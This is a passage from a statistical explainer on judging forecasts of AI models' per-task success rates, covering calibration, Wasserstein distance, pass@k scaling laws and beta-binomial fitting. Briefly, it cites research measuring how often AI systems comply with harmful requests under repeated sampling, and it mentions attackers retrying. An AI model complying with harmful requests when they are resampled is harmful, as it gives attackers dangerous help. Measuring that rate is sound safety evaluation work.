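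The remedy is to apply the same chance variation to the predictions. If every prediction sᵢ is right, the expected share of tasks with x successes in k attempts is

(1/N) Σ (k choose x) sᵢˣ (1 − sᵢ)ᵏ⁻ˣ.

Simulating attempts from the predictions, as in the earlier test of W₁, gives the same answer. For five attempts at each of the example tasks, the forecasts imply these numbers of tasks:

| Forecast | No success | 1 success | 2 successes | 3 or more |
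|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, shuffled | 882 | 76 | 19 | 23 |
| Low | 922 | 38 | 18 | 23 |
| 900 hardest called impossible | 926 | 33 | 18 | 23 |
| Constant | 815 | 170 | 14 | 1 |
| Evenly spread, random | 167 | 167 | 167 | 500 |

An evaluator would observe about 882 tasks with no success, give or take 8. The low forecast now looks clearly worse than the exact one. The W₁ distance between the observed rates and the rates each forecast implies is about 0.010 for the low forecast and about 0.003 for the exact one, with the latter due entirely to chance.

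Squared error has a simpler correction, which works like the one for the squared ECE but on each task instead of each bin. The evaluator subtracts an estimate of the noise, p(1 − p)/k:

Corrected squared error = mean of [(s − r)² − r(1 − r)/(k − 1)]

The denominator is k − 1 because r(1 − r) is on average (k − 1)/k times p(1 − p). The correction therefore needs at least two attempts per task. With five attempts, it lowers the constant forecast's squared error from 0.0180 to its true value of 0.0129, and the exact forecast's from 0.0051 to 0.

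These figures are averages. Over 1,000 tasks, the exact forecast's corrected error has a standard error of about 0.0005, so the low forecast's true squared error of 0.00007 is far too small to detect this way.

### Tasks that never succeed

A task that fails k times in a row may still have a success probability well above zero. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the probability at which such a run of failures would happen 5 percent of the time:

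(1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3/k.

The approximation is good for a few dozen attempts or more. The exact bound is 0.45 after five failures and 0.03 after 100. It takes 299 failures to bring the bound below 0.01 and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.001.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, reports eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. The model Gemini never fully passed 6 of them, and the model Opus never fully passed 8. The upper bound on the success rate for each of these tasks is 0.31. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the model Astra made five attempts at each of 50 tasks. In the standard setting, it succeeded every time on 42 tasks, four times out of five on 2 and never on 6. The upper bound for each of those 6 is 0.45.

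Results on the other tasks in a benchmark can make these bounds more informative. Astra had no tasks with one, two or three successes. If its six failed tasks all had a success probability of 0.3, the chance of 30 straight failures would be about 1 in 44,000, so their success probabilities are probably much lower. Gemini passed 19 of its 25 tasks at least once but not every time. With so many mixed results, its six failed tasks may include some that it can do fairly often. A model with a 0.2 chance of passing a task will fail it eight times in a row 17 percent of the time.

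In the example set, 882 tasks had no success in five attempts. About 856 of them have a success probability of 0.01, and the other 26 have a probability of 0.20. Their average success probability is 0.016, which is above zero but far below the bound of 0.45. An evaluator would need to know the distribution of success probabilities across tasks to calculate this average.

### Recovering the distribution

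Even two attempts per task provide information about that distribution. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an example in which each of many coins is flipped twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and the rest land once each way, almost all the coins must be nearly fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. In the example tasks, by contrast, the success probabilities must vary widely. If every task had a success probability of 0.04, only 1.6 tasks in 1,000 would succeed on both attempts, but on average 14.5 do.

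Tian and colleagues extend this reasoning to more attempts. The average of p² over tasks, together with the average of p, determines the variance, and averages of higher powers, or moments, describe the shape in more detail. With k attempts per task, an evaluator can estimate the average of pʲ for every j up to k, without bias, as

the mean over tasks of (x choose j)/(k choose j).

For one task, the estimate of the jth moment is the share of all groups of j attempts in which every attempt succeeded. A computer then searches for the distribution on a fine grid between 0 and 1 whose moments are closest to these estimates.

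Tian and colleagues tested the method on how often each of 25,156 airline flights left at least 15 minutes late. They treated the distribution from at least 50 records per flight as the truth, and the method recovered it closely from only six or ten records per flight. They also applied the method to the sex of puppies in about 8,000 Norwegian litters, estimating the moments from litters of at least ten. The chance of a male averaged about 0.497 and its square about 0.249. They could not distinguish this from every litter having a chance of one half, so nearly all the variation between litters could be luck.

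They also prove that the W₁ distance between raw observed rates and true probabilities can be as large as a constant times 1/√k, however many tasks there are. With enough tasks, the moment method reduces this to a constant times 1/k, so four times as many attempts cut the error to a quarter instead of a half. In the worst case, no method has an expected error below 1/(4k), because the results of k attempts depend only on the first k moments, and two distributions can share them all and still be 1/(2k) apart.

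*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) studies a more direct approach: choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. Its error is of order 1/k when k is at most about log N, where N is the number of tasks. For larger k, within limits, the error is of order 1/√(k log N), which is the best possible in that range. The moment method breaks down there because the data no longer determine the high moments well.

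But the most likely distribution may not be unique. Vinayak and colleagues explain that the data determine one best set of expected counts, which many distributions can produce. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) lists the method's lack of settings to tune as an advantage, but also warns that the solution may not be unique when attempts are limited.

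These guarantees are of little help when successes are rare. With five attempts, the worst-case limit of 1/(4k) is 0.05, and predicting 0 for every example task already falls within it, with a W₁ of 0.040. The guarantees cover success rates anywhere from 0 to 1 and are too coarse to describe the narrow cluster near zero.

Suppose 450 of the 900 hardest tasks were impossible and the other 450 had a success probability of 0.02. With five attempts each, about 857 of the 900 would never succeed and 42 would succeed once. If all 900 had a probability of 0.01, the numbers would be 856 and 43. No method could reliably distinguish these two cases using a single round of five attempts per task. With 100 attempts each, 63 percent of the tasks would succeed at least once if all had a probability of 0.01, compared with 43 percent if half were impossible.

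### Success within many attempts

Researchers call the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts pass@k. Since k already stands for the attempts an evaluator has made, m will stand for the number of attempts in question:

Share solved within m attempts = mean of 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Suppose an evaluator makes k attempts at each task and records x successes. If m is no larger than k, the mean of 1 − (k − x choose m)/(k choose m) across tasks is an unbiased estimate of the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds. For larger m, the answer depends on how the tasks' success rates are distributed near zero.

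Lowering the success probability of the 900 hardest example tasks from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes the distribution by a W₁ distance of only 0.009. But the share of them solved within 100 attempts falls from 63 percent to 1 percent, and the average number of attempts needed to solve one rises from 100 to 10,000. That difference matters a great deal to someone who can easily retry a task, or who worries that an attacker will.

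Training can raise the success rate on one attempt while lowering the share of tasks solved within many attempts, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting results for up to 256 attempts. Suppose training raised the success rates of the 20 easiest example tasks from 0.75 to 1 and the next 80 from 0.20 to 0.30, but lowered those of the other 900 from 0.01 to 0.001. The overall success rate on one attempt would rise from 4.0 to 4.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts would fall from 93 to 30 percent.

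A single attempt is a particularly bad basis for predicting the results of many. Yang and colleagues predicted results on 500 mathematics problems by assuming that a model would always solve a problem if one sampled answer was right and never solve it if that answer was wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error was 0.054 when predicting the result of one attempt and 0.154 when predicting the result of 64. A model with a 0.20 chance of solving a problem will usually fail on a single attempt but almost never on 64 in a row.

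### The power law

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance of failing m times in a row is (1 − p)ᵐ, which falls exponentially as m grows. But researchers have often found that the share of a benchmark's tasks still unsolved after m attempts falls more slowly, following a power law (in proportion to m raised to some negative power).

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace this to tasks with very low success probabilities. They prove that if the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like c·p^(α−1), for positive constants c and α, then for large m

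−log(share solved within m attempts) ≈ c Γ(α) m^(−α).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The left side nearly equals the unsolved share when that share is small. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in m implies a power law in the density near zero.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. The unsolved share is the integral of (1 − p)ᵐ times the density. For large m, only small values of p contribute, and there (1 − p)ᵐ is close to e^(−mp). Substituting z = mp gives

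m^(−α) · c ∫ e^(−z) z^(α−1) dz,

and the integral is Γ(α). Put less formally, the tasks that survive m attempts are mostly those with success probabilities below about 1/m, and their share shrinks in proportion to m^(−α).

Schaeffer and colleagues found such a concentration of low probabilities for Pythia language models on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and again in attempts to get several leading AI systems to comply with 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception. It complied with every request at least once within the sampling budget, so it had no group of extremely low probabilities, and its success rate rose faster than a power law. The example tasks would behave similarly, because none has a success probability below 0.01. After 1,000 attempts each, almost certainly none would remain unsolved.

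When α is small, retries reduce the unsolved share slowly. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted curves to published results on mathematics and coding problems and found typical exponents of about 0.35. At that value, halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts. Meir and colleagues add that when α is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite. An operator who repeats each task until it succeeds will eventually get stuck on one, so it is better to move on to another task after every failure.

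A power-law curve does not prove that tasks differ in this way. Levi also fitted the same results with a model in which successive attempts become less independent, and it matched them well for large numbers of attempts. Fresh samples from an unchanged model are independent by design, so differences between tasks seem the more likely explanation for such samples. The formula (1 − p)ᵐ does not apply to an agent that learns from its earlier failures.

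### Fitting counts instead of rates

Researchers who use a few attempts per problem to predict success within many attempts usually assume a shape for the distribution of success rates across problems. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted observed rates into bins and fitted a distribution to the number of problems in each. They used bins because a problem with no successes has an observed rate of 0, where the smooth curves they wanted to fit break down. On synthetic data, their method estimated the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success curve.

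Kazdan, Sullivan, Schaeffer and colleagues later found a flaw in the binned method (*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, 2025). They drew 10,000 success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 100 attempts at each. The binned fit put too much of the distribution near zero, which they attribute to the bins being widest there. Binning also treats observed rates as true probabilities, so a task with a true success probability of 0.20 is counted as nearly impossible if every attempt happens to fail.

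Their alternative fits the counts directly. It assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). The α is the exponent in the power law, and the mean is α/(α + β). Averaging the binomial formula over this distribution gives the beta-binomial likelihood:

P(x successes in k attempts) = (k choose x) · B(x + α, k − x + β) / B(α, β)

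B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The evaluator chooses the α and β that maximise the product of these probabilities over all tasks. A task with no successes needs no special treatment, and tasks can have different numbers of attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of more than a hundred problems, drawn from programming contests, MATH and a set of harmful requests. They treated the full records as the truth. In the main comparison, they gave each method only 10,000 attempts in total, or fewer than 100 per problem. The beta-binomial method came closest to the truth across models and datasets. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100 percent, and the binned method consistently underestimated the chance of success within many attempts.

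Part of the improvement may have come from how they allocated attempts. Their method gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, while the rival methods divided attempts evenly. On the real data, they found it hard to separate the effect of allocation from that of the beta-binomial model. In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 attempts, all divided evenly, the mean squared error in predicting success within 1,000 attempts was 0.030 for the binned method and 0.000017 for the beta-binomial method. Focusing on hard problems lowered the beta-binomial error to 0.000006. The simulation suited their method because it drew success probabilities uniformly from 0 to 1, which is a beta distribution. They also report that focusing on hard problems brings little or no benefit when most problems are hard, because there are few easy ones to take attempts from.

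The assumed shape of the distribution of success rates can matter a lot. Fitting the beta-binomial model to the average counts from five attempts at each example task gives α of about 0.09 and β of about 2.1. The fitted model implies 883 tasks with no success, 65 with one and 28 with two, compared with true averages of 882, 76 and 19. The fit is passable, but the model gives nearly 60 percent of tasks a success rate below 0.001, while no task in the example set has a rate that low. The model also predicts that 31 percent of tasks will succeed at least once within 100 attempts, while the true figure is 67 percent.

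A smooth curve fits the example set unusually badly because the set has three exact values, and it probably fits real benchmarks better. But Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited data would not guarantee a correct prediction if the curve's assumed shape is wrong. They also tried adding a separate group of impossible problems to the model. An evaluator can check the shape by making 100 more attempts at each of 50 tasks with no successes so far. In the example set, about 32 of these tasks would be solved at least once, while the fitted model predicts about 11. The check takes 5,000 attempts, as many as in the original data.

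### The log-odds scale

Differences near zero count for more if the evaluator converts probabilities to log-odds before measuring distances. Moving from 0.01 to 0.001 is then a change of 2.3, as is moving from 0.001 to 0.0001. The table compares the two scales, using the true success probabilities as the reference.

| Forecast | W₁ | W₁ in log-odds | Predicted share solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
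| Exact | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Low | 0.0081 | 2.1 | 19% |
| 0.0001 for the 900 hardest, otherwise exact | 0.0089 | 4.2 | 11% |
| Constant | 0.054 | 1.5 | 98% |
| Random | 0.460 | 4.2 | 99% |

The low forecast is much better than the constant one on the ordinary scale but worse in log-odds. In log-odds, predicting 0.0001 for the hardest tasks scores about as badly as predicting random numbers. That score may be fair if someone plans thousands of attempts per task, but it is absurd if they plan only one.

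The log-odds scale also has a practical problem, because the log-odds of 0 are minus infinity. With five attempts per task, this affects 882 of the 1,000 observed rates. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to every task, which turns no successes in five attempts into a rate of 0.083, or −2.4 in log-odds. Adding 0.05 of each instead gives −4.6, and adding 0.005 gives −6.9. The true value for most of these tasks is −4.6, but an evaluator can't tell which constant is right from a single task's data. With so many zeros, the measured distance depends mostly on which constant the evaluator chooses.

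Results from other AI systems can supply some of the missing information. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) use a model from psychological testing. In its simplest form, the log-odds of success equal the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. If slightly stronger systems solve a task half the time, five failures by a weaker one don't suggest that the task is impossible for it. Truong, Tu and colleagues tested the approach for repeated attempts on 12 language models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 samples per question, and describe the evidence as preliminary. Their fitting method takes observed rates as input, so it would have the same problem with zeros if there were only a few attempts per task. A likelihood based on the counts of successes and attempts would be safer.

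If the evaluator knows roughly how many attempts people will make, comparing the predicted and actual shares of tasks solved within that number is simpler than using log-odds. The true share solved within 100 attempts is 67 percent, so the low forecast's 19 percent and the constant forecast's 98 percent are both clearly wrong. This comparison stays finite when a prediction is 0, and it is barely affected by differences too small to matter within 100 attempts. The evaluator can measure the actual share by making 100 attempts at each of a random sample of tasks. With 200 tasks, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points.

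## Can the two distributions match while the predictions are wrong?

Yes, the shuffled forecast has the same distribution as the true probabilities, but it assigns them to the wrong tasks. About 18 of the 20 tasks with a prediction of 0.75 come from the hardest group, and on average only 4 percent of attempts at those 20 tasks succeed.

The constant forecast has the opposite fault. It is perfectly calibrated, but its distribution is wrong. With the exact and random forecasts, that makes all four combinations:

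| Forecast | Distributions match? | Calibrated? | W₁ | ECE | Mean absolute error per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Yes | No | 0 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| Constant | No | Yes | 0.054 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Random | No | No | 0.460 | 0.462 | 0.475 |

(The last column is the average of |s − p|, the gap between a task's prediction and its true success probability.)

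Rearranging predictions among tasks never changes their distribution, but it usually makes them poorly calibrated. Replacing each prediction in a group of tasks with the group's average success probability makes the predictions calibrated, but it removes the differences within the group from the distribution.

### What a distance proves about individual tasks

W₁ lies between two other quantities:

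|mean of s − mean of p| ≤ W₁ ≤ (1/N) Σ |sᵢ − pᵢ|

The left-hand inequality holds because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the difference of means but not in W₁. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) proves it in one line. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (2021) shows that the difference of means equals W₁ if one sorted list lies entirely above the other. The low forecast comes close to this case because its sorted predictions are never above the sorted success probabilities, and both quantities are 0.0081.

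The right-hand inequality matters more here. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves that however two sets of numbers are paired, the mean absolute difference is at least the area between their cumulative curves, and that pairing them in sorted order gives exactly that area. For example, if 90 percent of tasks have a success probability of at most some threshold x but only 40 percent have a prediction that low, then at least 50 percent of tasks have x between their prediction and their success probability. Adding up this minimum share over all thresholds gives W₁, and adding up the actual share gives the mean absolute error, so the mean absolute error is at least W₁.

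W₁ is the mean absolute error under the most favourable pairing of predictions with tasks, so a large W₁ proves that the predictions are wrong even if nobody knows which prediction belongs to which task. The actual error can be larger, so a small W₁ proves very little. *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) gives the corresponding upper limit, which comes from pairing the highest predictions with the lowest success probabilities. For predictions with the same distribution as the example tasks, the mean absolute error can be anywhere from 0 to 0.060, and the shuffled forecast's error of 0.056 is close to that maximum. For predictions spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the range is 0.46 to 0.51, so the distributions alone show that those predictions are wrong.

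When successes are rare, even useless forecasts have small absolute errors, so the shuffled forecast's error of 0.060 may seem better than it is. Predicting 0.01 for every task gives an error of 0.030, about half as large.

With only a few attempts per task, the bound still works if the evaluator compares the observed rates with the rates the predictions imply. An attempt with success probability p can be modeled as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeding if the number is below p. If the same number decides a simulated attempt with predicted probability s, the two results differ only when the number falls between s and p, which happens with probability |s − p|. The expected gap between a task's simulated and observed rates is therefore at most |s − p|. Apart from sampling error, the W₁ between implied and observed rates is then still no larger than the mean absolute error.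 The bound can fail if the evaluator compares the predictions directly with the observed rates, because even an exact forecast, with a mean absolute error of 0, then has a W₁ above 0.

### Why calibrated predictions should vary less than the truth

If a forecast is calibrated, the tasks with prediction s have an average success probability of s, or E[p | s] = s. The law of total variance splits the variance of the success probabilities into differences between groups of tasks with the same prediction and differences within those groups:

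Var(p) = Var(E[p | s]) + E[Var(p | s)].

Calibration lets us replace E[p | s] with s:

Var(p) = Var(s) + E[Var(p | s)].

The last term can't be negative, so calibrated predictions never vary more than the true success probabilities. They vary less whenever tasks with the same prediction differ in difficulty. The last term is also the mean squared error of the predictions against the true success probabilities, because s is the average of p within each group.

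If a forecaster can tell the 900 hardest example tasks from the other 100 but can't distinguish among those 100, the calibrated predictions are 0.01 for the 900 and 0.31 for the 100. The variance of these predictions is 0.0081, compared with 0.0129 for the true probabilities. The difference of 0.0048 is the squared error from giving the 100 easier tasks the same prediction.

Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, describes a forecaster with noisy information. The quantity being predicted has a mean that varies across cases with a variance of 1, and the forecaster sees that mean plus random noise. If the noise has a variance of 0.5 and the forecaster reports the noisy value, the predictions have a variance of 1.5 and are too extreme. Multiplying them by two thirds makes them calibrated but reduces their variance to 0.67, below the true variance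 of 1. Predictions scaled to have the correct variance of 1 would still be too extreme, because the actual average would be 0.82 when the forecaster predicted 1.

Observed success rates vary more than the true probabilities because they also include chance variation. With five attempts at each example task, their standard deviation is about 0.134, compared with 0.114 for the true probabilities and 0.090 for the forecast of 0.01 and 0.31. A calibrated forecaster's histogram can therefore look much too narrow next to a histogram of observed rates, even though the forecaster has used limited information well. *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation* (2019) describes the same pattern in survey statistics, where direct estimates vary too much and Bayesian estimates, which shrink towards an average, vary too little.

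### What happens when a forecaster stretches the predictions

The forecaster could make the two distributions match by changing 80 of the 0.31 predictions to 0.20 and the other 20 to 0.75. But the forecaster doesn't know which tasks should get which value. If the choice is random, 31 percent of attempts succeed in both groups. W₁ falls from 0.018 to 0, but the predictions are no longer calibrated.

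Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, calculated how much such a match must increase the error in image restoration, where the most accurate reconstructions don't have the same distribution as real images. Suppose the best possible estimate has mean squared error D and its distribution is a Wasserstein-2 distance W₂ from the true one. If the estimates must have exactly the true distribution, the lowest possible error is D + W₂², which is never more than 2D.

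The example reaches that maximum because the forecaster has no information for ranking the 100 easier tasks. The squared error against the success probabilities doubles from 0.00484 to 0.00968. The increase can be much smaller. If the true values and the estimates both follow a bell curve and the best estimates explain half the variance, making the two distributions match exactly raises the squared error by only 17 percent.

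Freirich and colleagues also show that weighted averages of the best estimate and the matched one give the lowest possible mean squared error at each W₂ distance in between. Weighting the two equally halves the W₂ distance and adds only a quarter of the mean squared error that full matching adds.

| Predictions for the 900 hardest tasks and the other 100 | Calibrated? | W₁ | Squared error against success probabilities |
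|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01; 0.31 for all 100 | Yes | 0.018 | 0.00484 |
| 0.01; 0.255 for 80 and 0.53 for 20, at random | No | 0.009 | 0.00605 |
| 0.01; 0.20 for 80 and 0.75 for 20, at random | No | 0 | 0.00968 |
| 0.002; 0.381 for all 100 | No | 0.029 | 0.00540 |

The last row uses constrained Bayes, which stretches estimates away from their average until they have the right variance. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) warns that the stretched estimates may still match a skewed true distribution poorly, because the method corrects only the mean and variance. The distribution of success rates is extremely skewed when most are near zero. Here, stretching lowers the estimates for the hardest tasks to a fifth of their true probabilities and increases W₁.

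The variance formula also shows that if a forecast is calibrated, a matching distribution proves that the individual predictions are right. If the distributions of s and p are identical, then Var(s) = Var(p), so E[Var(p | s)] must be 0. All tasks with the same prediction s then have the same success probability, and by calibration that probability is s. Calibration and equal variances are enough to prove this, even without first knowing that the full distributions match.

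### Marginal calibration

Forecasters have studied a similar distinction for continuous quantities such as wind speed, where each forecast is a distribution of possible values. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) calls a set of forecasts marginally calibrated if the average of the forecast distributions equals the long-run distribution of outcomes. In one of its examples, a number μ is drawn from a bell curve around 0 for each case, and the outcome then varies around μ. A forecaster who always predicts values around −μ is marginally calibrated, because −μ has the same distribution as μ, but the predictions for individual cases are wrong, as they are in the shuffled forecast.

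*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives an even closer example. The forecaster draws a value at random from the distribution of outcomes and predicts it with certainty, without using any information about the case. This forecast is also marginally calibrated, but outcomes don't match the individual predictions.

Resin and colleagues also show that ordinary calibration always implies marginal calibration. This is consistent with the constant forecast, which is calibrated but has the wrong distribution of success probabilities, because the two checks apply to different outcomes. For a single attempt, the outcome is success or failure, and marginal calibration requires only that the mean prediction equal the base rate, which is true of the constant forecast. The distribution of success probabilities can be detected only from repeated attempts, and the constant forecast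 is not calibrated for those because it implies far too few tasks that succeed twice in two attempts.

Two attempts per task are therefore enough to distinguish the constant forecast from the exact one. Among tasks with prediction s, the share that succeed twice should be s² if every prediction is exact. The actual share is s² + Var(p | s), so any excess over s² shows that these tasks differ in success probability in ways the forecast missed. Smaller errors take a lot of data to detect. The forecast of 0.01 and 0.31 implies 9.7 double successes per 1,000 tasks, while the true average is 14.5. The standard error is about 3, so an evaluator could easily miss the difference.

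### Sharpness subject to calibration

A forecast can be calibrated but uninformative, so Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest calibrated forecasts. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, regardless of what happens. In their simulation, the average width of the 90 percent prediction intervals was 3.29 for a forecaster with full information and 4.65 for one who always predicted the long-run distribution.

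For a single attempt, a prediction s is sharp if it is close to 0 or 1, so its average variance s(1 − s) is a natural measure, with lower values meaning sharper forecasts. If the forecast is calibrated, its mean is the base rate b, and

mean of s(1 − s) = b(1 − b) − Var(s).

Among calibrated forecasts, the sharpest is the one whose predictions vary most. The average of p(1 − p) over the predictions p, which is also the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast, is 0.0384 for the constant forecast, 0.0303 for the forecast of 0.01 and 0.31, and 0.0255 for the exact forecast. No calibrated forecast can be sharper than the exact one, because its predictions cannot vary more than the true probabilities do.

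The calibration requirement has to be strict because, as Gneiting and colleagues note, a marginally calibrated forecaster can be sharper than one who knows the truth. Suppose a forecaster predicts 1 for 40 randomly chosen tasks and 0 for the other 960. The mean prediction is 0.04 and the sharpness is perfect, but only 4 percent of the tasks with a prediction of 1 would succeed.

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration leads to the ideal forecast. Pohle reports that Tsyplakov later proved this for forecasts that are calibrated at every prediction, but points out that real forecasts rarely are, and that forecasters may have to trade calibration against information. When successes are rare, accepting approximate calibration can badly mislead an evaluator. The low forecast has an ECE of only 0.008 and a sharpness value of 0.017, so it looks better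 than the exact forecast, but it is just overconfident that hard tasks will fail. Proper scores avoid this problem because they account for both calibration and sharpness.

### When the distribution is what matters

A forecast can be useful for some purposes even if it assigns the right probabilities to the wrong tasks. Suppose an operator plans to repeat every example task until it succeeds. The average number of attempts per task is the mean of 1/p, so the whole set takes about 90,400 attempts. The shuffled forecast gives the right total, while the constant forecast, though calibrated, gives only 25,000. But the shuffled forecast doesn't help in choosing tasks. An operator who made one attempt at each of the 100 tasks it ranks highest would expect 4 successes instead of 31.

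W₁ also limits the error in the predicted share of tasks solved within m attempts. That error is at most m × W₁, because the chance of at least one success in m attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, changes by at most m times the change in p. For the low forecast and ten attempts, the limit is 8.1 percentage points and the actual error is 7.7. With 100 attempts, the limit rises to 81 points, which is too loose to be of much use.

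Simulations need the right distribution too. A researcher might generate artificial tasks to find out how many attempts a benchmark needs to detect an improvement. Using the constant forecast would make every artificial task equally hard, and even a more informative calibrated forecast would make the tasks too similar in difficulty. It makes sense to use calibrated predictions for decisions about single tasks and a separate estimate of the distribution for simulations.

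Comparing distributions can also expose errors that another check misses. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts from each of four forecasters and applied a standard test of whether outcomes fall equally often in each part of the forecast distributions. All four passed, although two had distorted forecasts. A plot of the average forecast distribution minus the distribution of outcomes exposed both. This advantage disappears when each outcome is a single success or failure, because the standard test is then equivalent to ordinary calibration, as Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions*.

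Sometimes the evaluator can compare only the two distributions, because a developer has published only a histogram of predictions or a benchmark's owner won't reveal which task is which. The evaluator can still easily prove gross errors. If half the predictions are above 0.5 but only 2 percent of the tasks have a success probability that high, at least 48 percent of the tasks must have a prediction on the wrong side of 0.5. But if the two histograms match, the evaluator can't tell without the task labels whether the forecast is exact or assigns the right probabilities to the wrong tasks.

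## Why can predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 mislead?

Predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a mean of 0.5, whereas the mean of calibrated predictions equals the base rate. An even spread therefore can't be calibrated unless half of all attempts succeed. The proof takes one line. If a fraction s of the attempts with prediction s succeed, for every s, then averaging over all predictions gives

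mean of s = mean of E[p | s] = mean of p = b.

Uniform predictions imply 500 successes on the example tasks, but the actual number is about 40. Ten attempts are usually enough to reveal the problem. If the predictions were calibrated, a randomly chosen task would succeed half the time, and ten such tasks would produce at most one success about 1 percent of the time. In the example set, ten random tasks produce at most one success 94 percent of the time.

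The gap between the mean prediction and the base rate also explains why the evenly spread and random forecasts have almost the same ECE. The ECE can't be smaller than this gap, however well a forecast ranks the tasks.

### How many high predictions a low base rate allows

A low base rate also limits how many calibrated predictions can be high. If 100 of the 1,000 tasks had calibrated predictions of 0.5 or more, those tasks alone would produce at least 50 successes, which is more than the whole set produces. The general rule is Markov's inequality:

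share of predictions that are at least t ≤ b/t.

| Prediction of at least | Most that calibration allows at a base rate of 4% | Uniform predictions | Exact forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 75% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 50% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.4% | 10% | 0% |

At least half of all calibrated predictions must be 0.08 or lower. An evaluator can check this limit with only the base rate and a histogram of the predictions, without knowing which prediction belongs to which task.

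These limits are loose, because a set of tasks can reach them only if the tasks with lower predictions never succeed. In the example set, at most 36 tasks can have a calibrated prediction of 0.5 or more. These would be the 20 tasks most likely to succeed and 16 of those with a success probability of 0.20, for an average success rate of 51 percent.

### Why an even spread looks good

In a reliability diagram with ten bins, the evenly spread forecast has 100 tasks in every bin, while the exact forecast has tasks in only three. A reader who doesn't know the base rate could easily think that the first forecaster covered the whole range of difficulty and the second made little effort.

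A wide spread of predictions can also be mistaken for discrimination, the ability to separate likely successes from likely failures. Evenly spread predictions have a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.11 for the exact forecast. The random forecast has the same histogram as the evenly spread one but ranks tasks no better than chance.

The evenly spread forecast ranks tasks as well as the exact one. If an evaluator published only the forecast's AUROC and a histogram of its predictions, readers would have little reason to suspect that the average prediction was more than twelve times too high.

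The wide spread doesn't make the predictions sharper, either. Sharper forecasts have a lower average s(1 − s). For uniform predictions that average is 0.167, more than four times the value for the constant forecast.

### Percentiles, ignorance and balanced test sets

Evenly spread numbers are often percentiles. Suppose a forecaster sorts 1,000 tasks from least to most promising and gives the task in position i the value i/1,000. The values will be evenly spread no matter how hard the tasks are. A value of 0.85 means the task looks easier than 85 percent of the others, but in the example set, such a task has a success probability of 0.01. Percentiles can help decide which tasks to attempt first, but they shouldn't be read as probabilities of success.

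Some forecasters represent having no information about a task's success probability with a uniform distribution, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The best prediction for every task is then the average of those values, 0.5. Drawing each prediction at random from that distribution instead adds 1/12, or about 0.083, to the mean squared error.

A forecaster who starts from a uniform distribution should also update it with results. After x successes in k attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives a prediction of (x + 1)/(k + 2). If the forecaster pools one attempt at each of the 1,000 example tasks and sees 40 successes, the prediction is 41/1,002, or 0.041. Applying the rule to each task separately makes the predictions too high on average. With five attempts per task, a task with no successes gets a prediction of 1/7, or 0.14, and the mean prediction is 0.17, more than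 four times the base rate.

Predictions can also be evenly spread because someone chose the test tasks to cover a range of difficulty. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI benchmarks increasingly use item response theory to select informative examples. The theory models success as a function of ability and difficulty. In its simplest version, an attempt is most informative when its chance of success is one half. A benchmark built from such attempts would have far more successes than a set of tasks on which most attempts fail, and a forecaster who learned from it could expect too many successes elsewhere.

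The selected tasks may not have the intended difficulty either. In simulations based on six language-model benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues found that the fitting methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable results for individual tasks, particularly when there were few models or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

If a forecast is calibrated on a set with base rate b₀, the forecaster can sometimes convert it for a set with base rate b₁ by rescaling the odds:

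new odds = old odds × [b₁/(1 − b₁)] / [b₀/(1 − b₀)]

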